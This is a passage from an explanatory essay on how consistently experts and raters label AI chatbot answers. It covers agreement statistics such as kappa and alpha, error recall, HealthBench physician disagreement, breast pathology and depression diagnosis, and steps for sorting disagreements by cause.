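α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels for the same item differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study would differ. For the pharmacists, D_o is 0.12 and D_e is about 0.18, so alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a severity scale from 1 to 4, for example, squaring the differences makes a disagreement between 1 and 4 count nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

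Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". These names are only conventions, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low when raters are checking drug doses.

### Agreement depends on what raters have to do

Raters agree most when they can compare an answer with a verified one. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two raters labelled answers from 17 models this way, and kappa was at least 0.94 for every model. Their rules counted a fabricated claim presented as fact as a hallucination, and a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty as an ordinary error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 for 300 answers to short factual questions. Kappa was lowest, at 0.69, for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, but with about 100 answers per test the difference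 could be due to chance.

Agreement is lower when raters must also find the evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had raters check 185,445 short claims against Wikipedia and label each one supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Raters had to judge whether the sentences they had selected, without anything they already knew, gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to reject it. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The researchers advised raters to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. When five raters labelled the same 7,506 claims, Fleiss' kappa was 0.68.

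Raters wrote the FEVER claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead used 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Raters read the fact-checker's article, broke its reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and gave a verdict. They could disagree with the article but could not cite it. A fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covered claims that were technically true but misleading.

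The researchers reported a Randolph's kappa of 0.619 on 100 claims that a second group of raters rechecked, which implies that the raters chose the same label about 71% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the same labels was 0.503, which is the fairer comparison with FEVER's 0.68. The 100 claims had already passed a filter in which another rater saw only the questions and answers and gave a separate verdict. If that verdict differed from the first, new raters repeated both steps, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset had needed a second attempt.

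Physicians judging medical answers do not agree much better. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated five models' answers to 200 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. They were to mark an answer correct only if it was medically accurate, sufficiently complete and free of false statements. Vague answers counted as incorrect. The physicians could see the flashcard's own answer, but they did not discuss cases or practise together beforehand. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.612.

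These results also show how kappa depends on the mix of labels. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the small model Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656), because only 13.6% of its answers were correct and physicians could often agree just by rejecting them.

Philipp and colleagues also let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and left those answers out of the agreement figures. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The kappa of 0.612 therefore leaves out some of the most difficult judgements.

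*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement in this group. Two doctors compared 129 atomic claims from AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. They decided whether the review supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. After several rounds of practice, they agreed on 69% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.519. Each claim took about six minutes, so all 129 would take one doctor almost 13 hours.

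The same doctors agreed more on a related task, in which they decided whether an AI-written conclusion included each of 119 facts from the reviewers' own conclusion. They agreed on 83% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.658. That task had two labels instead of three, and the doctors only had to search a short conclusion for each fact instead of a long review. Either difference could explain the higher agreement.

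| Study | What raters did | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Compared answers with verified ones | Not reported | κ 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* | Judged answers to short factual questions | 90% | κ 0.81 |
| Thorne and colleagues | Checked short claims against Wikipedia | Not reported | Fleiss' κ 0.68 |
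| Philipp and colleagues | Judged clinical answers, with a reference answer | 84% | κ 0.61 |
| Jung and colleagues | Compared claims with medical reviews | 69% | κ 0.52 |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Checked real-world claims against web pages | About 71% | Fleiss' κ 0.50 |

The order of the table fits the idea that agreement falls as raters have to find and interpret more evidence. But the studies also differ in their raters, number of labels and how common errors were, so small differences between rows mean little.

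### Training, suggestions and new raters

Raters using the same guideline can reach different levels of agreement depending on how researchers prepare them. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), three doctors answered 93 questions about trial reports and reached an alpha of only 0.58. The researchers gave each doctor personal feedback on recurring problems and let them revise their answers, which raised alpha to 0.84. On 113 new questions, alpha was 0.75. This is the best estimate of what the doctors learned, since some of the rise to 0.84 may have come from correcting particular answers.

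Raters can also agree because they start from the same suggestion. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians marked the faulty steps in chains of medical reasoning, and pairs who worked independently on 1,000 cases reached a kappa of 0.691. But both members of each pair saw the same computer-proposed labels, which stood unless a physician changed them. If these labels anchored the physicians' judgements, some of their agreement came from following the system.

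Agreement can change when different raters follow the same instructions. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2022 study in which two people judged 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms. In both studies, raters had to say whether each definition contained factually incorrect information, rate the severity of any error from 1 to 4, and search the internet when they weren't sure. Alpha for whether a definition contained an error fell from 0.59 to 0.466 with the new raters, who were doctoral students in psychology. Alpha for severity fell from 0.55 to 0.132.

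The new labels also changed which system looked best. Both original raters had flagged 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's, but in the repeat the figures were 57% and 54%.

Florescu and colleagues then gave the medical definitions to two medical students and the physics definitions to two people trained in physics. Alpha for errors rose to 0.682 in medicine and 0.790 in physics. The physics pair disagreed about only one of 42 definitions, but because they judged nearly all of them wrong, a second disagreement would have lowered alpha to about 0.65 or less.

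### How many errors raters find

Agreement figures don't show how many errors the raters all missed. To find that out, researchers need to compare the raters' work with a more thorough check and measure error recall, the share of real errors that a rater finds. Thorne and colleagues did something similar for evidence. Their raters found 72% of the relevant sentences that expert raters found with no time limit. Many of the omissions were harmless because the experts had listed more evidence than was needed, such as dozens of film credits when one is enough to show that somebody is an actor.

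In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of them, they had told the model to include a factual error. Twenty first-pass raters labelled the responses section by section. These raters were medical professionals, students in medical training or AI researchers. A section counted as correct if it was accurate enough to share with the patient or caregiver who had asked. Raters could also mark a section down for overstating or understating certainty, risk or urgency.

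On the 1,741 sections that all raters agreed contained a claim, two raters gave the same label about 85% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all of the agreement was on sections that neither rater flagged. The raters unanimously chose "error" for only six sections.

To find out what the raters had missed, Cecil and Freedman had the language model GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections. They then sent 834 sections to adjudicators. Raters had disagreed with one another or with the model on 95% of these. Doctors with verified credentials reviewed the sections using their own knowledge, and a separate group of fact-checkers compared them with published sources. The doctors found errors in 692 sections, about 40% of all the sections that contained claims.

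First-pass raters found only 21% of the errors that the doctors identified and 20% of those that the fact-checkers identified. However, 87% of the sections the raters flagged contained an error according to the doctors. Many of the missed errors mattered, since the doctors said in 35% of their initial judgements that a section contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

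The 21% may be partly due to the guidelines. The researchers had told first-pass raters to expect most sections to be accurate and not to feel obliged to verify references, whereas the doctors could count a non-existent reference as a minor error. The doctors found errors in 65% of cases before reading the comments left by the raters and the model, and in another 20% afterwards, so persuasive comments may have led them to accept some errors that weren't real. On the other hand, any error that every rater and the model overlooked is missing from the calculation, which makes recall look higher than it was.

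The doctors did not agree on a clear standard either. Two of them reviewed the same 114 sections. Both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on the other 22. They therefore agreed on 81% of the sections, but alpha was only 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27), because they labelled so many sections as errors that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Nearly all these sections had reached the doctors because somebody had already disagreed about them. The result suggests that a single doctor's verdict is a weak reference for disputed cases, which are the ones that most need adjudication, but it does not show how well doctors would agree on a random sample.

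GPT-5 found 71% of the errors that the doctors accepted and 80% of those that the fact-checkers accepted. These figures favour GPT-5 because the researchers had used its flags to choose which sections to adjudicate. When they ran GPT-5 again, it typically found 67% of the doctors' errors, and another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, found 59%. Both models did far better than a single first-pass rater, but GPT-5 still missed some errors that people had caught.

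A company that used only the raters' unanimous labels would have reached the wrong conclusion about GPT-5. The raters unanimously identified six errors, so only 2% of the sections that the model flagged would have counted as correct detections. After the doctors adjudicated, the figure was 90%.

Medical training did not make first-pass raters better at finding errors. The AI researchers found 37% of the errors in the sections they read, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%. The groups read different sections, so these rates are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each response, while the medical professionals could rely on memory.

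Other raters have missed errors too. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on MedExpert, a collection of medical answers that experts had already labelled. It flagged 65 sections that the experts had left unmarked, and new medical adjudicators accepted 51 of them as errors. Some fell outside what MedExpert was meant to record, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but others could have caused harm. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found a smaller gap when they checked short summaries against a source. A second pass with a language model's help raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the first pass had found roughly three-quarters of them.

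Cecil and Freedman accept that more training or tighter guidelines might make raters more consistent, but warn that the resulting definition of accuracy could be too narrow to match what people ordinarily mean by "correct". For example, a company could tell raters to flag only statements that a published source directly contradicts. The raters would probably agree more often, but they could not flag an answer that recommends aspirin without mentioning the risk of bleeding.

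### Adding more raters

If one rater finds 21% of errors, several raters should find more between them. Suppose three raters each find 21% and miss errors independently. The chance that all three miss a given error is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.49, so together they find about 51%. Ten such raters would find about 91%.

This works only if the company counts an error whenever at least one rater flags it. If it requires a majority of the three, it will catch 11% of errors, fewer than a single rater would. Majority voting catches more errors than a single rater only when each rater finds more than half of them. But accepting every flag also means accepting every false alarm, so someone still has to review the flags.

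This study allows a limited test of whether raters miss errors independently. In a typical section, when one first-pass rater flagged an error, a second rater flagged the same section about 21% of the time. If their misses were independent, the figure should be roughly 18%, after allowing for false alarms. The small difference suggests only a slight tendency to catch the same errors. But the 18% depends on an estimate of recall that leaves out errors nobody found. If there were many of those, true recall was lower and the raters' misses overlapped more than the comparison suggests.

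Overlap between raters is also likely, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose a third of errors are easy, and each rater finds 60% of those but only 1.5% of the rest. Each rater's recall is still 21%, but three raters together find only 34% of errors instead of 51%. Raters with similar training may also miss the same errors, probably more often than the unusually mixed group in this study did.

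### Judging sentences instead of whole answers

Another way to improve agreement is to give raters less text to judge at once. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* with six physicians and 300 answers to real patients' questions. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and human physicians each wrote a third of the answers. Three physicians rated each answer, either as a whole or up to six sentences at a time, with each sentence highlighted in context. They judged whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it communicated risks.

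Agreement on correctness, measured by Randolph's kappa, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences. It was still 0.88 when the researchers counted a whole answer as incorrect if any of its sentences was rated incorrect. But Randolph's kappa gives raters full credit for agreeing that correct text is correct, and the physicians rated nearly every sentence as correct. The first-pass raters in Cecil and Freedman's study agreed about 85% of the time, which would give a Randolph's kappa of about 0.70, although their alpha was 0.15. The physicians agreed more often about sentences, but they weren't necessarily better at agreeing on which sentences were wrong.

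Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, since a sentence may be relevant only because of what surrounds it. Agreement on whether answers communicated risks stayed low with both methods. A physician judging this has to notice missing warnings, which highlighting one sentence doesn't reveal.

Rating each sentence separately may also stop raters from confusing correctness with length. Physicians' answers were the shortest, and they averaged 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when raters judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that, when judging whole answers, raters gave the longer AI answers credit for their extra detail. Or raters may have marked the short answers down for omissions, which sentence ratings would miss.

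Rating individual sentences takes longer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating a whole answer and gave similar results to rating six. But a company that checks three sentences to measure a model's average accuracy may not check the sentence with the wrong dose. Rating sentences also didn't make the physicians more consistent with themselves. When they rated six answers again at the end of the study, they gave the same correctness rating 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences, though six answers are too few to be conclusive.

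Cecil and Freedman found that raters agreed no more when judging sections (alpha 0.15) than when judging whole responses (alpha 0.16). But the overall ratings did not reflect many of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed. When a response had only one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate".

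## Finding out why experts disagree

A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not what a guideline writer should do about it. Suppose two pharmacists read the same chatbot answer about aspirin, and only one marks it accurate. If the question didn't give the patient's age, each pharmacist may have assumed a different one. They may have understood "accurate" differently, or one may have missed a line. Or they may have read carefully and understood everything the same way, but still disagree about whether a short answer has to mention ulcers. Clearer wording in the guidelines would settle what "accurate" means, but it wouldn't stop a pharmacist from missing a line.

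### How often physicians disagree in HealthBench

One of the few attempts to measure these causes uses HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of which came from language models. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months. Each criterion describes something an answer might do, such as telling a person with chest pain to call an ambulance, and has positive points for good behaviour or negative points for bad. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

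Physicians also tested how consistently people apply 34 of these criteria, each of which fits many conversations. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer, and disagreed on 22.5% of them. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would have agreed on about 65% of cases. This makes kappa roughly 0.36.

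HealthBench's developers suggested many reasons for the disagreement, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and physicians' different specialties and attitudes to risk. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to find out how much some of these contribute.

### Splitting up the variance

Their main method, variance decomposition, starts by writing each label as a number, 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". It then treats the label as a sum:

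label = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is how lenient a physician is compared with the others, and the criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to meet. The method estimates the share of the total variance that comes from each part.

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

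The 2.4% means few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A company with similar raters would gain little from finding the harsh ones and retraining them.

The 15.8% means that answers meet some criteria more often than others, which would be true even if physicians never disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore ran a second analysis to predict whether the physicians disagreed on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the measure.

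They conclude that better criteria alone would do little to raise agreement. But their analysis only compares 34 existing criteria. If all 34 left a word like "appropriate" undefined, they might all cause the same amount of disagreement. Differences between the criteria would then explain none of the variance, even though rewriting all 34 might help a great deal.

A factor that explains little of the variance can also make a large practical difference. Suppose physicians disagreed on 14% of cases for half the criteria and on 31% for the other half. The variance between the two halves would be about 0.007, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 22.5% is 0.174, so the criterion would explain only about 4% of the total. Yet rewriting the worse half to match the better half would reduce overall disagreement from 22.5% to 14%, a drop of more than a third. The real criteria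 may not fall into two such distinct groups, but disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about asking the user for more information.

Borgohain and Mariathas also examined whether physicians' disagreement was related to the wording of the criteria. Three language models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement), and labelled about 70% as normative. Physicians disagreed more over criteria with more normative wording, but the effect was small. The models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative (a kappa of 0.43), so the study may have underestimated the effect.

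### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result for a guideline writer concerns the conversations rather than the criteria. Physicians had recorded, for 711 of the prompts, whether the user's question involved uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare how often graders later disagreed about the answers.

| Kind of prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
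|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement (how often experts disagreed divided by how often they didn't) were 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, when information was missing and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, when there was no uncertainty. The odds were therefore about 2.55 times as high when information was missing. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

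Physicians can agree that medicine has no settled answer to a question, and mark down a response that hides this. For example, two physicians who know the USPSTF's 2022 advice could agree that a healthy 55-year-old should make an individual decision about aspirin. But if the question doesn't give the patient's history, they may disagree because one imagines a healthy person and the other imagines somebody who has had an ulcer.

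If the prompts with missing information had produced disagreement at the 13.2% rate, these 8,526 cases would have had about 31% fewer disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that the kind of prompt explains only 3.4% of the variance. Both figures describe the same data, but the 31% is a better guide for a company that wants to know how many disagreements it could prevent.

The 31% figure holds only if missing information caused the extra disagreement, which the comparison can't prove. It did not adjust for which criterion the physicians were judging. Prompts with missing information may have come with more criteria about asking the user questions, which physicians found especially hard to agree on, so some of the effect could come from the wording of those criteria. A better test would add the missing facts to a random half of the conversations and have new physicians grade the answers.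 The result about medical uncertainty is also limited, because the physicians who labelled the prompts first had to agree that the uncertainty was genuine. Physicians might disagree more when grading answers to questions where the labellers couldn't agree on that.

Real users leave facts out, so adding the missing facts to test questions isn't always the right fix. If a company adds a patient's kidney function to every test question, its raters may agree more often, but they won't see whether the chatbot would have asked for it. The guideline could instead specify what a good answer should do when the fact is missing: "If the right dose depends on kidney function and the user hasn't given it, the answer must ask for it or give the dose for each range."

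### Why the remainder is not tacit knowledge

The remaining 81.8% includes agreement as well as disagreement, so it doesn't measure how much of expert judgement no rule can capture. The formula has no term for the answer, so the remainder includes cases where both physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and another didn't. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this part. Two physicians' labels for the same case differed about 22% of the time, and the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 0.07 lies between cases. The criterion accounts for 0.03 of this, and agreed differences between answers account for the other 0.04, which is roughly a quarter of the remainder.

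Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remainder with two terms from *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise comes from a person's consistent reactions to particular cases. For example, one physician may always be strict about bleeding and relaxed about dizziness, while another does the opposite. Occasion noise is chance variation, such as a physician labelling the same answer differently after lunch. HealthBench's data can't separate the two, because no physician judged a case twice. Also, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed there was no majority to show whose view was unusual.

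A physician's consistent reactions could reflect tacit knowledge, but they could equally reflect a misconception or a greater fear of lawsuits. Tacit knowledge that all physicians share also wouldn't appear as disagreement. If every physician senses that an answer is dangerous but none can explain why, HealthBench records two matching labels. The amount of unexplained disagreement is therefore a poor measure of how much experts know but cannot state.

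Many of the criteria also concern how a chatbot should behave rather than whether its facts are right. HealthBench's conversations test, among other things, whether the chatbot asks for missing details, sends emergencies to hospital and expresses the right amount of doubt. *Position* (2026) classified the 1,135 criteria in a separate set, HealthBench Professional, and found that 150 were not clinical, such as those about formatting. Published guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 and contradicted 28. A physician who follows the relevant guideline might refuse to apply one of those 28 as written, and the resulting disagreement would be due to an error in the criterion.

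Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from rules that are unclear only for certain answers. In their own test, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians judge the same Chinese-language answers from 11 models, which produced 82,500 pairs of judgements. The criteria were more specific than HealthBench's 34, and many named a drug, a dose or a laboratory threshold. Agreement averaged 0.772 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Because physicians marked about half the criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54. That is higher than in HealthBench, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the more specific criteria alone.

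Agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. It often fell when an answer was broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who shouldn't take a drug. One physician could accept an implied warning while another required an explicit one. The same criterion would cause no trouble with a more explicit answer, so comparing only the criteria would largely miss the problem. But a single rule could settle it: "Mark a warning as present only if the answer states it."

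Nobody has yet found a good way to predict from the text which cases physicians will disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas tried features such as the length of the answer and the number of qualifying words, then numerical representations of the full text. They measured the chance that a disputed case would get a higher predicted risk of disagreement than an undisputed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The simple features scored 0.58, and the best text representation scored 0.488.

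### Diagnosis by long-established criteria

The physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria were new to them and might have agreed more with practice. Pathologists have used written criteria to classify breast biopsies for decades. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 practising pathologists to diagnose 60 biopsies each. Their diagnoses matched the consensus of three leading experts 75.3% of the time.

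That average combines very different rates of agreement for different diagnoses. The pathologists matched the experts on 96% of readings of invasive cancer but only 48% of readings of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Elmore and colleagues point out that breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, while the diagnostic categories impose boundaries on it. Even when a rule clearly defines each side of a boundary, some biopsies can still fall very close to it.

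*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier study in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies twice and didn't always agree with their own first diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Matched the expert panel | Matched their own earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to a milk duct) | 84% | 84% |
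| Atypia | 48% | 53% |

The two columns measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared too closely. Still, if a pathologist repeats her own diagnosis of atypia only about half the time, pathologists would often disagree even if they all held the same standard. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of HealthBench's remainder. This is a guess by analogy, and judging a biopsy is quite unlike judging a chatbot's answer.

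The study also doesn't show the best that written criteria can achieve. Elmore and colleagues chose to include many difficult biopsies, supplied one slide for each, and gave the pathologists no standard definitions or training. The expert panel could also be wrong. Its members agreed unanimously on 75% of the biopsies before discussing the rest, and there was no evidence that their diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than those of the 115 pathologists.

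In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) gave 13 specialists ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. The specialists had to decide only whether each biopsy showed atypia, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.22. One reason they disagreed was that some treated the loss of the cells' normal alignment in one direction as evidence of atypia, while others treated it as evidence against. A guideline could specify which interpretation is right, or at least which one to use.

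After two meetings, kappa rose to about 0.6, though alpha was only 0.48. The specialists now agreed unanimously on two biopsies that had divided them. On another, the vote changed from 10 to 3 for atypia to 6 to 3 against it, and one remained split at 5 to 4. Some specialists did not vote the second time, so their absence may explain part of the change. No one could check which votes were right. In all ten patients, a second, larger biopsy was benign and the first annual mammogram was normal.

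Written criteria have had mixed results in this field. El Sheikh and colleagues cite a European study in which 23 pathologists used predefined criteria for one form of atypia and reached a kappa of only 0.35. They also cite another study in which pathologists reached excellent agreement after receiving a written summary, a tutorial and an instruction to call doubtful cases "not atypical". That instruction makes labels match without making anyone better at judging a doubtful biopsy. It can still be sensible if missing atypia does little harm, but a company that told raters "when in doubt, mark the answer correct" would hide the errors it most needs to find.

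### Diagnosing depression

Psychiatric diagnosis depends even more on written rules, because there is usually no laboratory test. The American Psychiatric Association publishes these rules in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. Before the fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013, researchers tested the new rules by having two clinicians separately interview the same patients. Borgohain and Mariathas report that, across 23 diagnoses, the clinicians' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from below 0.20 for the least reliable diagnoses to 0.60–0.79 for the most reliable. For major depression it was 0.28.

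A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The clinician still has to decide whether each symptom is severe and frequent enough to count. If a patient has about five symptoms, two clinicians who disagree about only one can reach opposite diagnoses. The clinicians also interviewed patients separately, so a patient might have mentioned sleeping badly to one and not the other. A kappa of 0.28 therefore reflects missing information as well as the wording of the rule.

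Decades of work on criteria in pathology and psychiatry haven't guaranteed agreement, but that doesn't mean rules are useless. Agreement varied greatly between diagnoses within each field, and it also varies between tasks when experts judge AI answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored answers with written criteria agreed 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on a set about managing patients.

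### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are closer to the raters who judge chatbots, because they decide whether statements are true and publish their verdicts on a scale. Two studies of their agreement seem to contradict each other. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact's verdicts on politicians' statements with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two outlets rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on ambiguous statements in the middle of the scale, such as those PolitiFact would call "half true" or "mostly false".

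*"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for investigating rumours. Both sites had checked 749 of the same claims. After adjusting for minor differences between the rating scales, the researchers found conflicting verdicts on only one claim.

Much of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers defined agreement. If one outlet calls a claim "false" and the other "mostly false", a strict comparison counts this as a disagreement, while an adjusted one may not. The claims also differed. A rumour that a celebrity has died is usually either true or false, whereas a politician's statement about unemployment may combine a correct number with a misleading comparison. The results are compatible if fact-checkers usually agree on whether a claim is basically true but often disagree on how misleading a partly true claim is.

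High agreement between fact-checkers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they choose which claims to check and may prefer those with a clear answer. The second outlet to check a claim can read the first one's article, so their verdicts may not be independent. A company that gives its raters a random sample of chatbot answers and hides their labels from one another should expect less agreement than fact-checkers show.

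### Sorting disagreements by cause

Pathology researchers have shown that sorting disagreements by hand can explain many of them. *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014) analysed 16 hours of discussion in which three experts worked through 201 biopsies. Some disagreements came from poor slides or too little tissue. In others, someone had put a written diagnosis in the wrong category, which led the researchers to design a standard electronic form. Most disagreements that came from the pathologists themselves were differences of opinion about whether a biopsy met the criteria, especially for atypia. The three experts eventually agreed on every case, unlike El Sheikh and colleagues' specialists.

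*A Framework for Evaluating Diagnostic Discordance in Pathology* gives figures for a similar process. An expert's diagnosis initially differed from the recorded one in 131 of 407 cases (32.2%). A detailed review found 12 cases with errors in the data, such as missing slides or mistakes in copying the diagnosis. Of the other 395 cases, only 38 (9.6%) had a difference large enough to matter clinically. In 20 of those 38, the original pathologist or the expert had considered the case borderline.

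A company could sort its raters' disagreements in four steps:

1. Look for slips. Check that both raters saw the same answer and that the system recorded their labels correctly. After a few weeks, give each rater the item again without showing her either label. If she changes her label and can point to something she missed, correct it. If she changes it for no clear reason, the case may be too close to call, and averaging labels from more raters will help more than rewriting the rule.
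2. Look for missing information. Ask each rater separately what she assumed about the user and which further fact would change her label. Supply that fact and have both raters label the item again. If they now agree, add the fact to the item or, if real users often leave it out, write a rule for what an answer should do without it.
3. Look for vague wording. Ask each rater to explain in her own words what the rule requires. If their explanations differ, rewrite the rule, add an example on each side of the line, and relabel earlier items that the change affects.
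4. Treat what is left as a real difference. Ask both raters for their reasons and look for evidence that would settle the matter. If a reliable source supports one of them, add it to the guideline. Otherwise, keep both labels and record the reasons.

The raters should answer separately before they discuss an item. In a discussion, a junior pharmacist may give way to a senior one, and the company would then record a consensus without learning what caused the disagreement. The raters also learn things from a discussion that are never written into the guideline. The company should therefore test a rewritten rule with new raters and new answers, to see whether the improvement comes from the wording or from the discussion.

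The specialists reviewing one of El Sheikh and colleagues' biopsies couldn't agree about a group of large cells, so they ordered an extra stain, a chemical test that shows which proteins the cells contain. The result surprised them, and after discussing it they agreed that the biopsy showed atypia. Changing the written criteria wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the original slide lacked the information they needed.

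These steps take too long to apply to every item, and a company that pays for only one rater per item won't know where its raters would disagree. Asking raters to flag their doubts can help. In Elmore and colleagues' study, pathologists matched the expert panel on 82% of biopsies when they didn't want a second opinion and on 63% when they did. These flags are a modest signal, and raters won't flag what they don't know they are missing, but collecting them takes almost no extra work.

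Real differences are the hardest to handle, because most ways of combining labels treat the minority as mistaken. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling and argue that researchers too often dismiss disagreement as noise. The paper describes a study of social media posts from Chicago in which students saw less aggression than people from the community did. A majority vote among students would have removed the knowledge the researchers needed. The argument is strongest for judgements like this one, which depend on experience and culture, and it gives no reason to keep a label that misstates a drug's maximum dose.

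*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, offers one way to preserve real disagreement between experts. It uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. A model has to give the right answer on the clear cases. For the ambiguous ones, the test compares the model's answers with the range of physicians' opinions, so a model doesn't lose marks just for siding with a minority.

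Sometimes a company needs a single label even when experts disagree. If two pharmacists still can't agree on whether a short answer about aspirin must mention ulcers, the company can decide that it must and put this in the guideline. Both pharmacists can then apply the rule, even if one thinks it is too strict, and their labels will match. The company should state in the guideline that these labels record whether an answer follows company policy, so that no one later mistakes the policy for a medical consensus.

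## What is lost when non-experts apply the rules

The people who disagreed in HealthBench and the biopsy studies were doctors. Companies often give similar work to people with no training in the subject, such as the Gemini contractors who could no longer skip questions outside their field. How much worse their labels are depends largely on whether they can look up the answer.

### Questions a search engine doesn't settle

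GPQA, a test published in 2023, shows how little web access can help non-experts. Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that other people could not easily find the answers online. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, PhD-level experts answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question.

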